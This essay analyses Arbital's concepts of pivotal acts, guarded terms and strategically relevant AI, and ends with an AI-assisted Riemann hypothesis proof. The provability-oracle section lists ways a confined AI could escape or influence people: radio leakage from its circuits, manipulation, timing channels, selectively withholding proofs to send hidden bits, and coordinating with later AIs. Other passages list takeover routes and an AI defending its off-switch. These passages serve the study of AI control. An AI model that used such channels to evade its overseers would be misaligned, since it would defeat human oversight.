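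This verdict is hard to reconcile with the billion-year test. If a black ace is worth nothing and a red ace is worth the whole potential value of the future, the card adds one per cent of that value. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" calculates that one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. By ordinary standards, that is a large difference a billion years later. The card fails only because, in Yudkowsky's words, it "would not qualitatively change the nature of the game". He sets no threshold between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty, so readers can't tell from the metaphor whether a thirty-point card is pivotal.

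The joker permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. The current page calls it "astronomically significant", the term that since 2021 has covered both good and bad events, so in the original vocabulary it was presumably pivotal. Yudkowsky notes that it is "not necessarily good", because its value depends on what a future without superintelligence is worth. Let *V* be the value of that future, on a scale where a black ace is 0 and a red ace is 1. Playing the joker gives *V* for certain, and continuing to deal gives *r* / (*r* + *b*) on average, so the joker is the better choice if *V* is greater than the chance of a win. If a modest but lasting human civilization is worth 0.2, playing the joker is better than continuing to deal when the chance of a win is 10 per cent, and much worse when it is 90 per cent.

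In Yudkowsky's theory of the two end states, a world that has permanently ruled out superintelligence is on its way to extinction, so few events could rule it out and still be good. The most obvious event that would rule it out is a plague or a war that kills everyone before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Whether time changes the odds

A card that makes the dealer 1 per cent slower or faster is not pivotal either, because the formula does not include speed. But the formula holds only if nobody can alter the remaining cards during the deal. Alignment researchers hope to alter them by turning black aces red before someone draws one.

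Yudkowsky had himself argued that extra time could improve the odds. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), he described the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. If friendly AI lost, he thought the most likely reason would be that it needed so much serial research, in which each insight builds on earlier ones. Many people could build parts of an unfriendly AI at once, and it would benefit more from computing power. A richer world would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He wrote that he would prefer worlds in which the default timelines to unfriendly AI ended in 2055 instead of 2035.

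If the necessary theory took 30 years of serial work beginning in 2013, for example, it would be ready in 2043. That would be too late for the first deadline but well before the second, so the delay alone would turn a loss into a win.

One commenter replied that if a slower economy does not change the proportion of work on each kind of AI, it "merely delays the time at which one or the other happens". In the illustration, halving the speed of both sides moves unfriendly AI from 2035 to 2057 and the theory from 2043 to 2073, so civilization still loses. The deck makes the same assumption. Dealing more slowly does not change the odds if it slows everyone equally, but it helps if it slows the builders of dangerous AI more than the people working on alignment.

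*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the 2013 post, disputes even the direction of the effect. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, which should favour research that is hard to divide up. The reply compares growth to slowing down time, because growth gives people more time to think. The uploads are an extreme version of this, except that only the alignment researchers speed up. Growth speeds up their rivals too, so whether it helps on balance depends on which side can use it better.

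Other readers thought the whole effect was tiny. One broke Yudkowsky's argument into a long list of claims and gave less than a 1 per cent chance that all of them were true. The reply was that almost any event can look improbable if someone turns one route to it into a long series of necessary steps and ignores the other routes. The post was about whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to slow the economy when they happened to arise. It did not propose slowing the economy as an effective project.

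So Yudkowsky is right about the 1 per cent card, but for a different reason from the one in the metaphor. If the first ace is twenty years away and each year of research adds one percentage point to the chance of a win, dealing 1 per cent slower gains about ten weeks and raises that chance by a fifth of a percentage point. On the same assumptions, dealing at half speed gains twenty years and twenty points.

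The list of pivotal events already allows for this, since it includes preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily". In the metaphor, that is a long pause between two cards, which can be pivotal only if people use it to change which aces remain in the deck.

Commenters on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* reached a similar conclusion about delays. One pointed out that a delay of a few years counts as pivotal if it comes with a way of turning those years into a good long-term outcome. For example, six years are enough if someone has a second plan that produces a win whenever humanity survives for six years after the first general AI. The same commenter preferred acts that allow as much delay as people turn out to need, because predictions that someone will do a very new thing within a set number of years often fail. Another had in mind a ten-year delay for solving alignment,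 which they thought would be much easier once people knew what general AI looked like.

The value of a delay also depends on how much time was left. In the discussion that preserves the old definition, one participant argued that destroying every computer-chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because the world would rebuild the factories and be back where it started. Another replied that the ten-year delay would be pivotal if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, since it would give researchers five to twenty times as long.

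### Adding up small improvements

The deck's second weakness is that Yudkowsky judges the cards one at a time and never considers the combined effect of many one-point cards. Eighty of them would raise the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent, the same change his pivotal card makes. If each card instead multiplied the odds by the same factor as the move from 50 to 51 per cent, it would take 110 cards to make that change. Someone who turned down every card that was not pivotal could therefore miss a change as large as the upload.

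A commenter on Raemon's post objected to the term for this reason, and did not accept that many small changes generally fail to add up. The commenter drew a comparison with a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many separate measures and layers of defence. A heroic intervention might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody plans a plant's safety around one. Another commenter replied that general AI would destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process led from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions.

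The arithmetic doesn't settle which of them is right, but the first commenter's position requires people to play eighty such cards before the first ace appears. If that is twenty years away, they must play four a year, each worth a percentage point of the entire future. A pessimist may doubt that even one such card has appeared so far.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that humanity needed to make a pivotal change, but thought that many people and institutions could bring it about together. In his example, the world acquires much better computer security and a network of devices that physically shut down any equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

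Unlike one-point cards, the parts of such a process vary in value depending on which other parts are in place. Devices in one country achieve little if a rogue AI can run in the country next door, so the first installations might add almost nothing and the last ones a great deal. The deck cannot represent this, because each of its special cards has a fixed effect whatever other cards have come up. A test that examined each part separately could reject them all, including those the complete network needs to work.

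The aces are also too simple because they come in only two colours, an assumption that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. If red aces can differ in value, people can improve the future without changing the odds. Suppose that half the aces are red and that each red one is worth 80 per cent of the best possible future. Raising their value to 90 per cent adds five percentage points of expected value, while turning one more ace in every hundred from black to red adds 0.8.

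## Why the term was guarded against stretching

Yudkowsky tried to protect the word "pivotal" with a rule of etiquette rather than by fixing how large an effect has to be to count. Arbital's page *Guarded definition* explains that someone who expects pressure to stretch a concept reserves a term for its narrow sense, and that stretching that term afterwards is "an unusually strong discourtesy". New cases qualify only if they clearly fit the definition and the people who reserved the term agree that they do.

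In the page's example, Alice argues that everything happens in nature, so all selection is natural selection, including shoppers' choices in supermarkets. She concludes that a programme on evolutionary biology should fund her paper on people buying food. Bob and his colleagues start writing about "ecologically natural selection", meaning things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that the new term covers supermarkets too, she breaks the rule.

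Alice may be honest, and her first argument, taken literally, isn't a bad one, but Bob keeps losing the words for what he studies. Still, the rule gives Bob a lot of power, because he can guard a term without Alice's consent and also decides the borderline cases. If he has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, she can't politely say so by proposing new members and has to attack the concept itself.

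### The strained route back to relevance

With "pivotal", Yudkowsky was worried about something that happens late in an argument. Someone claims that X matters greatly to how advanced AI turns out, and critics show that it matters less than that. The defenders of X are then tempted to look for some longer route by which it could still be "relevant". (This explanation and those below follow Arbital's wording since November 2021, which guards "pivotal act" and "existential catastrophe" separately.)

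Yudkowsky's first example is a theorem-proving AI that fails the double test. In a dialogue on Arbital, another Alice and Bob consider how an untrusted AI might escape from confinement, and they end with an extremely restricted machine. It can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A program checks each proof and then throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. The machine's defenders can still argue that it would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses. Yudkowsky answers that it would neither finish the alignment problem nor move it into a new phase, and the world would be in as much danger as before. He also gives a deliberately silly version of this defence, in which Google Maps helps save the world by shortening researchers' trips to work.

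He allowed that the theorem prover could be reconsidered. If a reader thought of some "spectacularly clever use" that put humanity on a direct path to winning, MIRI would reclassify the machine as a high-priority research avenue. So the guard rules out a type of argument but doesn't permanently exclude any particular machine.

### Pools with many inputs

In the best-known example, a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, and an applicant who tries may have nothing to show for it. It is much easier to write a paper on robotic cars putting truckers out of work, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker, and the applicant knows in advance that such a paper can be finished.

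If someone asks what truckers have to do with extinction, the applicant can say that unemployment could slow the world economy. That would make countries more hostile to each other, which would make an AI arms race harder to prevent.

Every step of this argument is possible, but Yudkowsky objects that it passes through a "large pool of goodness", to which truckers' jobs are one of very many inputs. Even on the generous assumption that better economic growth could raise the chance of a good future by five percentage points, and that truckers' unemployment accounts for a thousandth of that effect, solving the unemployment completely would raise the chance by 0.005 percentage points. A paper about it would add a small fraction of that.

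He contrasts this with the genie that uploads fifty researchers, which would not be adding to a large supply of uploads, because by default there would be none. This argument also involves a pool, since the uploads would be contributing to alignment research along with everyone else who works on it. But even if a thousand ordinary researchers were working on the same problem, the uploads would do about 99.8 per cent of the year's work. A pool in the argument is therefore a warning sign, but whether an act is pivotal depends on the size of its contribution.

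Even a tiny share of a pool can be worth having if the alternative is unlikely to succeed. An input that reliably adds a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of a win is worth as much as a 1-in-800 chance of raising that probability from 10 to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. He says that people should look for the "largest lowest-hanging fruit", which takes account of how hard the fruit is to reach. He also admits that nobody would need a qualitative word like "pivotal" if they could put solid numbers on each intervention, but he thinks they probably can't.

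### From a definition to a rule for choosing research

Yudkowsky calls the grant-seeker's argument a bait and switch. People are persuaded that "AI safety" is important by discussion of things with huge direct effects, such as a machine that turns every reachable galaxy into paperclips, but the work then done under that name is about truckers. This doesn't require dishonesty, because an applicant can sincerely believe every step of the argument. A narrow term helps by stopping people from assuming that the second subject is as important as the first merely because both have the same label.

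He then adds an argument from what he calls adequacy theory, which is about why good opportunities remain untaken. If something is hugely important and few people work on it, a barrier often keeps them away, and that barrier may be psychological. His example is describing a self-modifying AI whose goals provably stay stable. People find this problem frightening because they don't know whether they can make any progress, so they turn to something easier to understand. Someone willing to tolerate the fear may achieve unusually good results for their effort.

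Guarding the term matters when choosing research, because a search for neglected, high-impact work can succeed only if the category it searches is narrow. Once projects can qualify through indirect arguments that they add to a pool like "friendliness of nations toward each other", almost any project can. Some of these will also look good by the usual standards, because they won't unnerve anyone and their authors will know how to finish them. People will pick those, and the funder will end up paying for ordinary research that universities would have done anyway.

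As a warning about how grant programmes drift, I think most funders would recognise this.

 

The term has a gap as a rule for choosing research, because "pivotal" was defined for events and no research paper is an event of that kind. A proof about stable goals would not upset the gameboard any more than a paper on truckers would. To prefer the proof, a funder has to believe that it lies on a short route to something pivotal and that few other people are contributing the same thing. Both beliefs may be correct, but the definition doesn't establish either. Neglect is also ambiguous evidence, since people avoid some problems because they are frightening and others because they are hopeless. Yudkowsky concedes that the stable-goals problem may be too hard, but replies that the truckers paper would still make sense only if nothing neglected and tractable offered a better return.

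### Whether safety arrives in one step

In a 2022 post, Raemon wrote that most people had probably picked up "pivotal act" from context without reading the Arbital page, and complained that they were using it for anything that delayed general AI by a few years or decades. Some of them had seemed surprised, in person, to hear that a delay also needs a plan for using the time.

One critic replied under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people would do better to drop the term altogether, because it creates an "artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions" and nudges people towards heroics. The critic was probably the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, since the June 2022 essay *Continuity Assumptions* makes the same case and a reader of the EA Forum's copy thanks its author as "Jan".

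The critic called the term a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. A plan to destroy the world's AI chips with nanobots is clear, but it may be harder to carry out than less dramatic ways of reducing the risk. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. The rise of human intelligence is an obvious candidate for a pivotal event, but it wasn't an act that anyone carried out.

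The term's main defender was evidently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, since another reader criticized the case for doom, attributing it to Bensinger, and got a reply in the first person. He thought the historical challenge was weak because general AI is new, and the small impact of earlier processes does nothing to limit its impact. A rule of thumb that heroics rarely work also doesn't help people recognize an exception. He thought the tidy problem only seemed harder because its difficulty was easier to see, while people who stay vague never have to face the tradeoffs in their plans.

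The critic had claimed only that most safety comes from interventions other than heroism, as in a nuclear plant, not that heroism never works. The critic then separated two meanings of Bensinger's claim that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future. The critic found it highly implausible that no smooth path exists, but plausible that smooth paths exist and humanity won't follow one without significant deliberate effort. The critic hoped for "steering forces" along such a path. For example, developers may come to want parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better. The critic thought such forces could grow strong enough without any single event that people recognised as important at the time, but did not say that this incentive would be enough.

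The two are fairly close on the second meaning. Their remaining disagreement is over Bensinger's belief that humanity will die unless it uses some novel technology to stop general AI from proliferating. That belief is about technology and politics, so no definition of "pivotal" can support it.

*Continuity Assumptions* traces the dispute to a habit of thought. People who expect one sudden jump tend to expect others, and eventually they divide systems into weak and strong, and acts into weak and pivotal. In the thread, the critic gave the example that people who think only strong systems can perform pivotal acts start to assume that tools for understanding weak systems will be useless on strong ones. If the change from weak to strong systems is steep but continuous, there will be systems of intermediate strength, and developers may get more than one try at alignment.

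A reader of the essay asked what difference this makes if an AI goes from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. The reply was that developers with sufficiently fast oversight could still stop the training. Another reader thought the important question was whether the change would be too fast for people to respond. This seems a better way to put it, since continuous change helps little if people have no time to react. The essay grants that continuity does not imply safety.

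The comparison with a nuclear plant has its own problem, which came up in the same discussion. One reader listed what people would have to defend against in time if an AI were uncontrolled: nanobot attacks, tricks that start a nuclear war, plagues, sabotage of the power grid, the seizure of military hardware, and so on. In a reactor, several layers guard against the same accident. If five layers each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. Defences against five different attacks lack this redundancy, so with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one fails is 41 per cent. The reader thought that humanity would probably survive a single failure, unless it involved nanobots, but that two or three failures were quite possible.

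Raemon was unsure who was right about strategy, but answered that anyone who disliked the concept should not use the term "rather than water-down the word". Raemon still valued the underlying question of how humanity gets out of the acute risk period, MIRI's name for the time when someone could suddenly cause an existential catastrophe. Many vague plans sound helpful but would not achieve that even if combined. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe end a plan implies.

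This suggests a better rule than Arbital's, because it can apply to a set of measures together. A security measure could pass if it belongs to a plan that lists the other measures and shows how together they end the danger. The truckers paper would still fail, because no such plan depends on it.

### Whose manners, and whose field

Another reader opened the Arbital page because Raemon had urged people to, but gave up partway through. The reader had never heard of guarded terms and objected that Yudkowsky could not make something rude by announcing that it was, because rudeness depends on much wider agreement. The reader was also irritated by the number of terms, understandably, since the opening paragraphs contain nine names for three ideas, with three each for the good events, the bad events and the two together.

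This reader objected most to the statement that "AI alignment researchers" had run into a problem with the old usage and had changed it. The reader was about 95 per cent sure that this meant half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office, and felt that the wording made a few people's preference look like the custom of an entire field. The reader called this "frame control", roughly meaning getting others to accept a way of seeing things without openly arguing for it, but did not think anyone had done it on purpose. Although the reader had come to the page to learn the guarded meaning, they decided to go on using "pivotal act" the way other people seemed to, and so would learn the term from context, as Raemon had complained that everyone did.

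Raemon admitted there was some frame control but considered the reaction oversensitive. It seemed strange to Raemon to refuse to find out what Yudkowsky meant by the term, since it was in public use only because he had thought the concept important. Raemon also pointed out that Arbital was always in a sort of beta state, that Yudkowsky had more or less been writing a private textbook for a community he hoped to build, and that in 2015 nobody had a norm about acknowledging frame control.

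That defence justifies guarding the term against stretching, but not the sentence that caused the most offence. That sentence describes usage "as of late 2021", so it comes from the later edit. By then the page had readers outside MIRI, and its editor could have said whose usage had changed.

Someone else asked how a field can have precise technical terms if the people around it are free to stretch their meanings. One suggestion was that, instead of calling this discourteous, the writer could ask readers not to use the term in that sense and to ask their own readers not to. A request also aims to protect the term's meaning, but it doesn't claim an authority over manners that the writer lacks.

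### Guarding an everyday phrase

"Pivotal act" is made of two ordinary words, so a stranger is less likely to ask what it means than with Bob's odder phrase, "ecologically natural selection". One commenter thought it sounded like something a literature professor or a journalist would invent, "just screaming out" for exaggerated use. The commenter advised using an obviously temporary word while a concept is under discussion, then building the permanent name from the finished definition. An act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later might then be called a "gigayear benefit", a deliberately less catchy name. Writers could also paste in a standard footnote with the definition.

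Raemon basically agreed, and thought that people who coin jargon are responsible for choosing words that keep their meaning in conversation. An odd name doesn't fully prevent misuse, because people also misuse odd jargon to sound clever, but it makes the misuse harder to deny. Another commenter preferred acronyms, since nobody thinks they already know what an unfamiliar one means. The objection was that acronyms soon become crowded and hard to tell apart. A further commenter called the effort doomed, because jargon always shifts in meaning with context, and recommended that writers use more words and say which sense they intend.

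The later history supports the people who doubted the guard. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes C. Mayer complained that many people took the term to mean some dystopian version of "deploy AGI to take over the world". That reading makes the term too narrow, which a rule against stretching it does not prevent. Raemon's earlier complaint was about people who made the term too broad by counting any delay, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Pivotal Acts*, is a stub that lists posts without defining the term.

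## Which AI agents counted as strategically relevant

Arbital uses a separate term, "relevant powerful agent", for the machines that could bring about pivotal events. Such an agent has enough cognitive power to change humanity's situation in the value achievement dilemma. According to Arbital, an agent is irrelevant if it is too weak to make much difference, or if it is strong but has permission to do only things that don't matter. For example, a superintelligence that could only play chess would be irrelevant.

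Yudkowsky counts an aligned AI as relevant if people could use it to solve the dilemma, either on its own or as part of a larger plan in which no step amounts to "Then a miracle occurs". An early version of the page applied this test to every AI. That excluded AIs that destroy the world, such as a paperclip maximizer, because people couldn't use them to solve the dilemma. A later edit limited the test to aligned AIs and added that any agent is relevant if its existence can lead to a good or bad outcome on this scale.

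The page's example of a strategically relevant AI is one that solves the inverse protein folding problem, finding a chain of amino acids that will fold into a desired shape. It uses this ability to build nanotechnology and shuts down other AI projects. Yudkowsky adds that its programmers must also have good reason to think it safe enough to authorize.

One of the two examples of a strategically irrelevant agent is allowed only to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis. The other is a machine that outputs only verified proofs in higher-order logic, a formal language for mathematics. It stays irrelevant until someone can describe theorems whose truth would change the situation. Yudkowsky calls it a "hail Mary step" to build the machine in the hope that someone else will think of such a theorem.

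Yudkowsky was right to want a better word than "relevant", because on the page about pivotal acts he uses that word as his example of the imprecise language he was trying to prevent.

### Advanced agents

Arbital also uses the term "advanced agent" for an agent with enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event in the original sense, good or bad. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's permissions, so the chess-playing superintelligence is advanced but not strategically relevant. An agent is strategically relevant only if it is advanced and can use its power, either because its permissions allow it or because it can get around them.

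Whether an AI is "irrelevant" depends on what it will do if its restrictions hold. Restrictions can fail, and knowing only that an AI is irrelevant gives no information about how dangerous it would be outside its box. The term "advanced" describes what the AI could do in that case.

Yudkowsky wanted "advanced" to be a loose term for AI that people need to take seriously, whatever its design. If a program was building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's whole energy output, he did not care whether a philosopher would call it intelligent. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) sets a separate threshold for each safety problem, so an AI can be advanced enough to raise one problem but not another. For example, an AI will not try to protect its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it would interfere with its goals.

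A strategically relevant AI can also be narrow. Arbital counts an AI as potentially pivotal, whatever its other abilities, if it can predict how proteins fold, design new ones, and solve enough engineering problems to get from proteins to nanotechnology. All three abilities are necessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved the first in 2020, and no nanotechnology of this kind has followed.

A reader of that page complained that Yudkowsky switched between the view that researchers should focus on extremely powerful agents and the view that the main difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where an AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader wanted methods of control that would work across the whole range. The word "relevant" makes that range harder to see because it divides agents into two groups at a single point.

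### Would relevant agents be highly optimized?

Yudkowsky and Bagiński connect the term to a prediction. An agent powerful enough to be relevant will probably have gone through strong and general optimization, a process that keeps selecting whatever works better. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough:

- The practical ways of producing a powerful agent already involve a great deal of optimization.
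- An agent that becomes powerful enough will go on to optimize itself.

Yudkowsky gave the prediction a probability of 75 per cent, leaving a 25 per cent chance that both reasons fail. If the first reason had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the second would have to fail in half of those cases. The second seems less likely to fail, because people would have to stop a powerful agent from making an improvement it had reason to want. The prediction matters for safety because people can't count on a highly optimized agent to overlook an easy way around its restrictions.

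Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes the exception, a first pivotal AI that people build from algorithms they understand and run on a very large computing cluster. They monitor its thinking continuously and do not let it modify itself. This would make several difficult safety problems much simpler, but nobody knows whether such an AI could reach a pivotal level before rivals that did allow self-improvement.

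Forbidding self-modification may not be enough either. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI that could not change its own code might similarly build outside tools that think the way it would prefer to.

Readers were unsure what the prediction meant. One considered several possible meanings of "strong, general optimization pressures" without settling on any. Another said in a forum discussion that, on the natural reading, they would put the probability above 95 per cent, because nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by chance. But on that reading Yudkowsky's exception also confirms the prediction, because known algorithms are already highly optimized. The reader's example was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. Readers can't judge whether 75 per cent is too high or too low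 until someone specifies how much optimization counts as "strong".

A commenter on the page about known algorithms saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems helping to design their successors. The reply was that training a neural network could be called self-improvement, but that people still understand the algorithm. Today's large language models fit this only in part, because developers know the training algorithm well but cannot fully work out what the trained network has learned.

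### Making an AI safe one restriction at a time

The theorem prover from the guarded-term argument appears in the last stage of Arbital's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Yudkowsky left the second half of the dialogue as rough notes. Alice begins by proposing an AI that only answers questions, since this sounds much safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that people also have to consider what they give up by choosing it. A machine that can build nanotechnology might protect the world from other AIs, at least for a time, while a machine that only answers questions is further from being able to do so.

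To illustrate his point, suppose a working genie would lead to a win 80 per cent of the time and a working oracle 20 per cent. The oracle would then be the better project only if people were more than four times as likely to build it safely as the genie. Bob's figure, an oracle that is 0.01 per cent safer, falls far short of that.

Alice answers by adding restrictions, and Bob looks for what is wrong with each.

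| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | The flow of electrons in its circuits affects the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers |
| Nobody tells it about humans | It can deduce a great deal from its own code |
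| It gives answers of only a few bits | It can send information through its timing |
| People control the timing | A few bits do not seem useful for anything |
| People ask which of two policies would better get the world out of danger | It can choose the answer that steers the world towards a hostile AI |
| It outputs only proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, and a program checks them and reports 1 or 0 | This might actually work, but the machine is now useless |

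The timing objection is stronger than it may look, because an AI that can answer at any second of a day can convey about 16 bits through its choice among 86,400 moments, several times as much as a short answer. The objection about policies depends on a more controversial idea. Alice assumes that an untrustworthy AI has no reason to help a different AI built later, but Bob replies that the two could coordinate anyway, so any advice might serve the later AI.

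The last restriction works because people no longer have to trust the AI, only the checker, which can be a small and simple program. Even then, as Arbital's *Safe but useless* points out, people can rely only on a 1, which means that the theorem has a proof. A 0 may mean only that the AI chose not to give one.

The AI could still send information through its choice of which theorems to prove, a channel that Bob doesn't mention. If people submit a thousand provable theorems, the AI can decide separately whether to prove each one, so the pattern of successes could carry up to a thousand bits. One reader of the dialogue noticed that an AI that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway". How much trouble depends on what people do with the results. A laboratory that chooses its next AI design according to which theorems the AI proved is in more danger than a mathematician who files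 the results away.

### Which theorem would save the world?

Alice suggests that people could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could take mathematics beyond anything humans would achieve in two hundred years. Bob does not dispute this, but says that if such a box had existed from the beginning, some fields would be decades ahead while MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month.

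His reason is that MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want and then get stuck on whether it is true. He says they have never been stuck this way for more than about a week. They spend most of their time working out what the theorems should be. This is his account of one small group with an unusual research programme, and a field with many precise conjectures would benefit much more.

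Alice then wants the AI to also suggest theorems, such as one that shows the form of a "tiling" agent, which builds successors much like itself. Bob objects that this brings the danger back, because an AI that can outline a future AI has a rich output channel and could hide a trick in the outline that lets it take over.

Readers found that even the most restricted machine is more flexible than it looks. One compared it to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Another pointed out that a series of yes-or-no questions can extract a full solution. People ask whether some solution begins with 1, and if not, whether one begins with 0, then do the same for each later digit. A solution 1,000 digits long takes at most 2,000 questions. The machine could therefore deliver a complete design if people could define mathematically what makes a design good.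 But an AI could steer them towards the design it preferred by refusing to answer at well-chosen points, which is the same worry Bob had about suggestions.

Some people have tried to answer Bob's question. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects possible uses to refute a claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. In the comments, its writer estimated that only two or three of these uses were practical with systems people would build before the singularity. One critic doubted that people could state some of the problems formally without a strongly superhuman AI.

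The most ambitious answer is to prove theorems about AI systems. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling general AI, because no machine can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof takes little computation. It proposes opening up neural networks, distilling what they have learned into formal representations, and reasoning about those. If that worked, a theorem that a system will never do a certain thing would be worth having. But someone would still have to define that thing mathematically, in terms that cover the real world, which is much like the work that Bob says takes up most of MIRI's time.

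### The open problem

Yudkowsky generalizes the dialogue into a dilemma. Many safety proposals restrict an AI so much that it can't help with the larger problem. Proposals with enough impact to solve that problem generally face all the usual difficulties of making a powerful AI safe, especially if the AI has to act in the real world. *Safe but useless* compares the first kind to scissors in foam rubber, which are harmless and might still cut clay, though nobody has explained how cutting clay would help.

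Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* rejects the proposal that humanity build only provability oracles, because humanity cannot coordinate indefinitely on developing a single kind of AI, and an oracle does nothing to stop anyone from building another kind. If a treaty could hold for that long, the treaty, rather than the oracle, would be solving the dilemma.

The same page states the open problem, which is to find a task that makes great progress on the dilemma and that a limited AI could carry out. Yudkowsky suggests three kinds of limit:

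- The task has a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify, so that the AI is less likely to satisfy the words in some disastrous way. This also requires a reliable method for keeping side effects small.
- An AI made from known algorithms could do the task without improving itself, which avoids the problem of keeping its goals stable as it changes.
- The AI has so few options that people can foresee everything it might do, yet one of those options is a solution they could not have found themselves.

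The third is the hardest to picture. People must understand the options well enough to rule out a nasty surprise, but not well enough to find the answer themselves. Mathematical proofs can fit this description because they can be very hard to find but easy to check. The provability oracle was an attempt to use such cases, and it achieved safety, but there was no suitable problem for it to work on.

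The dialogue is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it seems. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, and nearly all of Alice's restrictions concern what information the AI receives or sends out. She never tries limiting the AI's goals or design, the first two kinds of limit on Yudkowsky's own list. He also didn't claim to have proved that no middle ground exists. The "Additional difficulties" section, which was meant to list what goes wrong with people's suggestions, contains only his note to fill it in later.

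More recently, *Bounded AI might be viable* has looked for the same middle ground, which it calls the "Goldilocks Zone". An AI in this zone would be capable enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but would lack the combinations of abilities that would make it catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky's dilemma implies that the danger begins at a lower level of ability than the benefit, which would leave the zone empty. No definition can rule that out, and whether the zone is empty may depend on the task. Yudkowsky next proposed the Task AGI, which people would limit to the abilities that one pivotal task requires.

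### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Arbital uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of irrelevance on three pages: the definition of a relevant agent, the dialogue, and the list of events that are not pivotal. The hypothesis is a mathematical conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

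The result followed a rapid series of others. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude could not, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new partial result. On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that AI had already shown the zeros to be at most 3/8 away from the line, so their real parts lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

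Arbital's classification holds as a judgement about the theorem. Yudkowsky allowed that knowing the answer possibly "somehow changes everything" for the dilemma, but nothing suggests that it does. Even within mathematics, the answer added less than its fame would suggest. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences already follow from the weaker result.

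Arbital's example is a machine permitted only to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody built one. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes "judicious and patient prompting" of one of Anthropic's unreleased models. Claude is a general-purpose language model, so its strategic relevance depends on what else it can do and is permitted to do. The proof alone doesn't make it relevant, but Arbital's example gives no reason to call it irrelevant either.

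The checking resembles the last stage of Alice's design. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers then tested the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these tests on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. So Alice was right that people can get trustworthy knowledge from an AI without trusting the AI.

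None of her other restrictions were in place. Alpöge exchanged ideas with Claude for months, and people kept the proof so that mathematicians could study it, whereas her checker would have discarded it. The checks show that the theorem is true, but they were not meant to show that working with the model was safe.

Yudkowsky was alarmed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which he calls the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. He thinks the methods should generalize to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

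The two views are compatible, though this may look like a reversal. A proof can leave the world's situation unchanged and still give people strong evidence about how close dangerous AI is. The Arbital vocabulary has no term for such an event. Yudkowsky had described a pivotal event as a hinge at which the best strategy changes, and someone who accepts his reading of the proof might well change strategy because of it. But the proof changed only what people knew about the danger, which already existed.

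The strength of the evidence depends partly on how much of the work Claude did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge's expert guidance. That seems right about this proof, but it is less reassuring about AI in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

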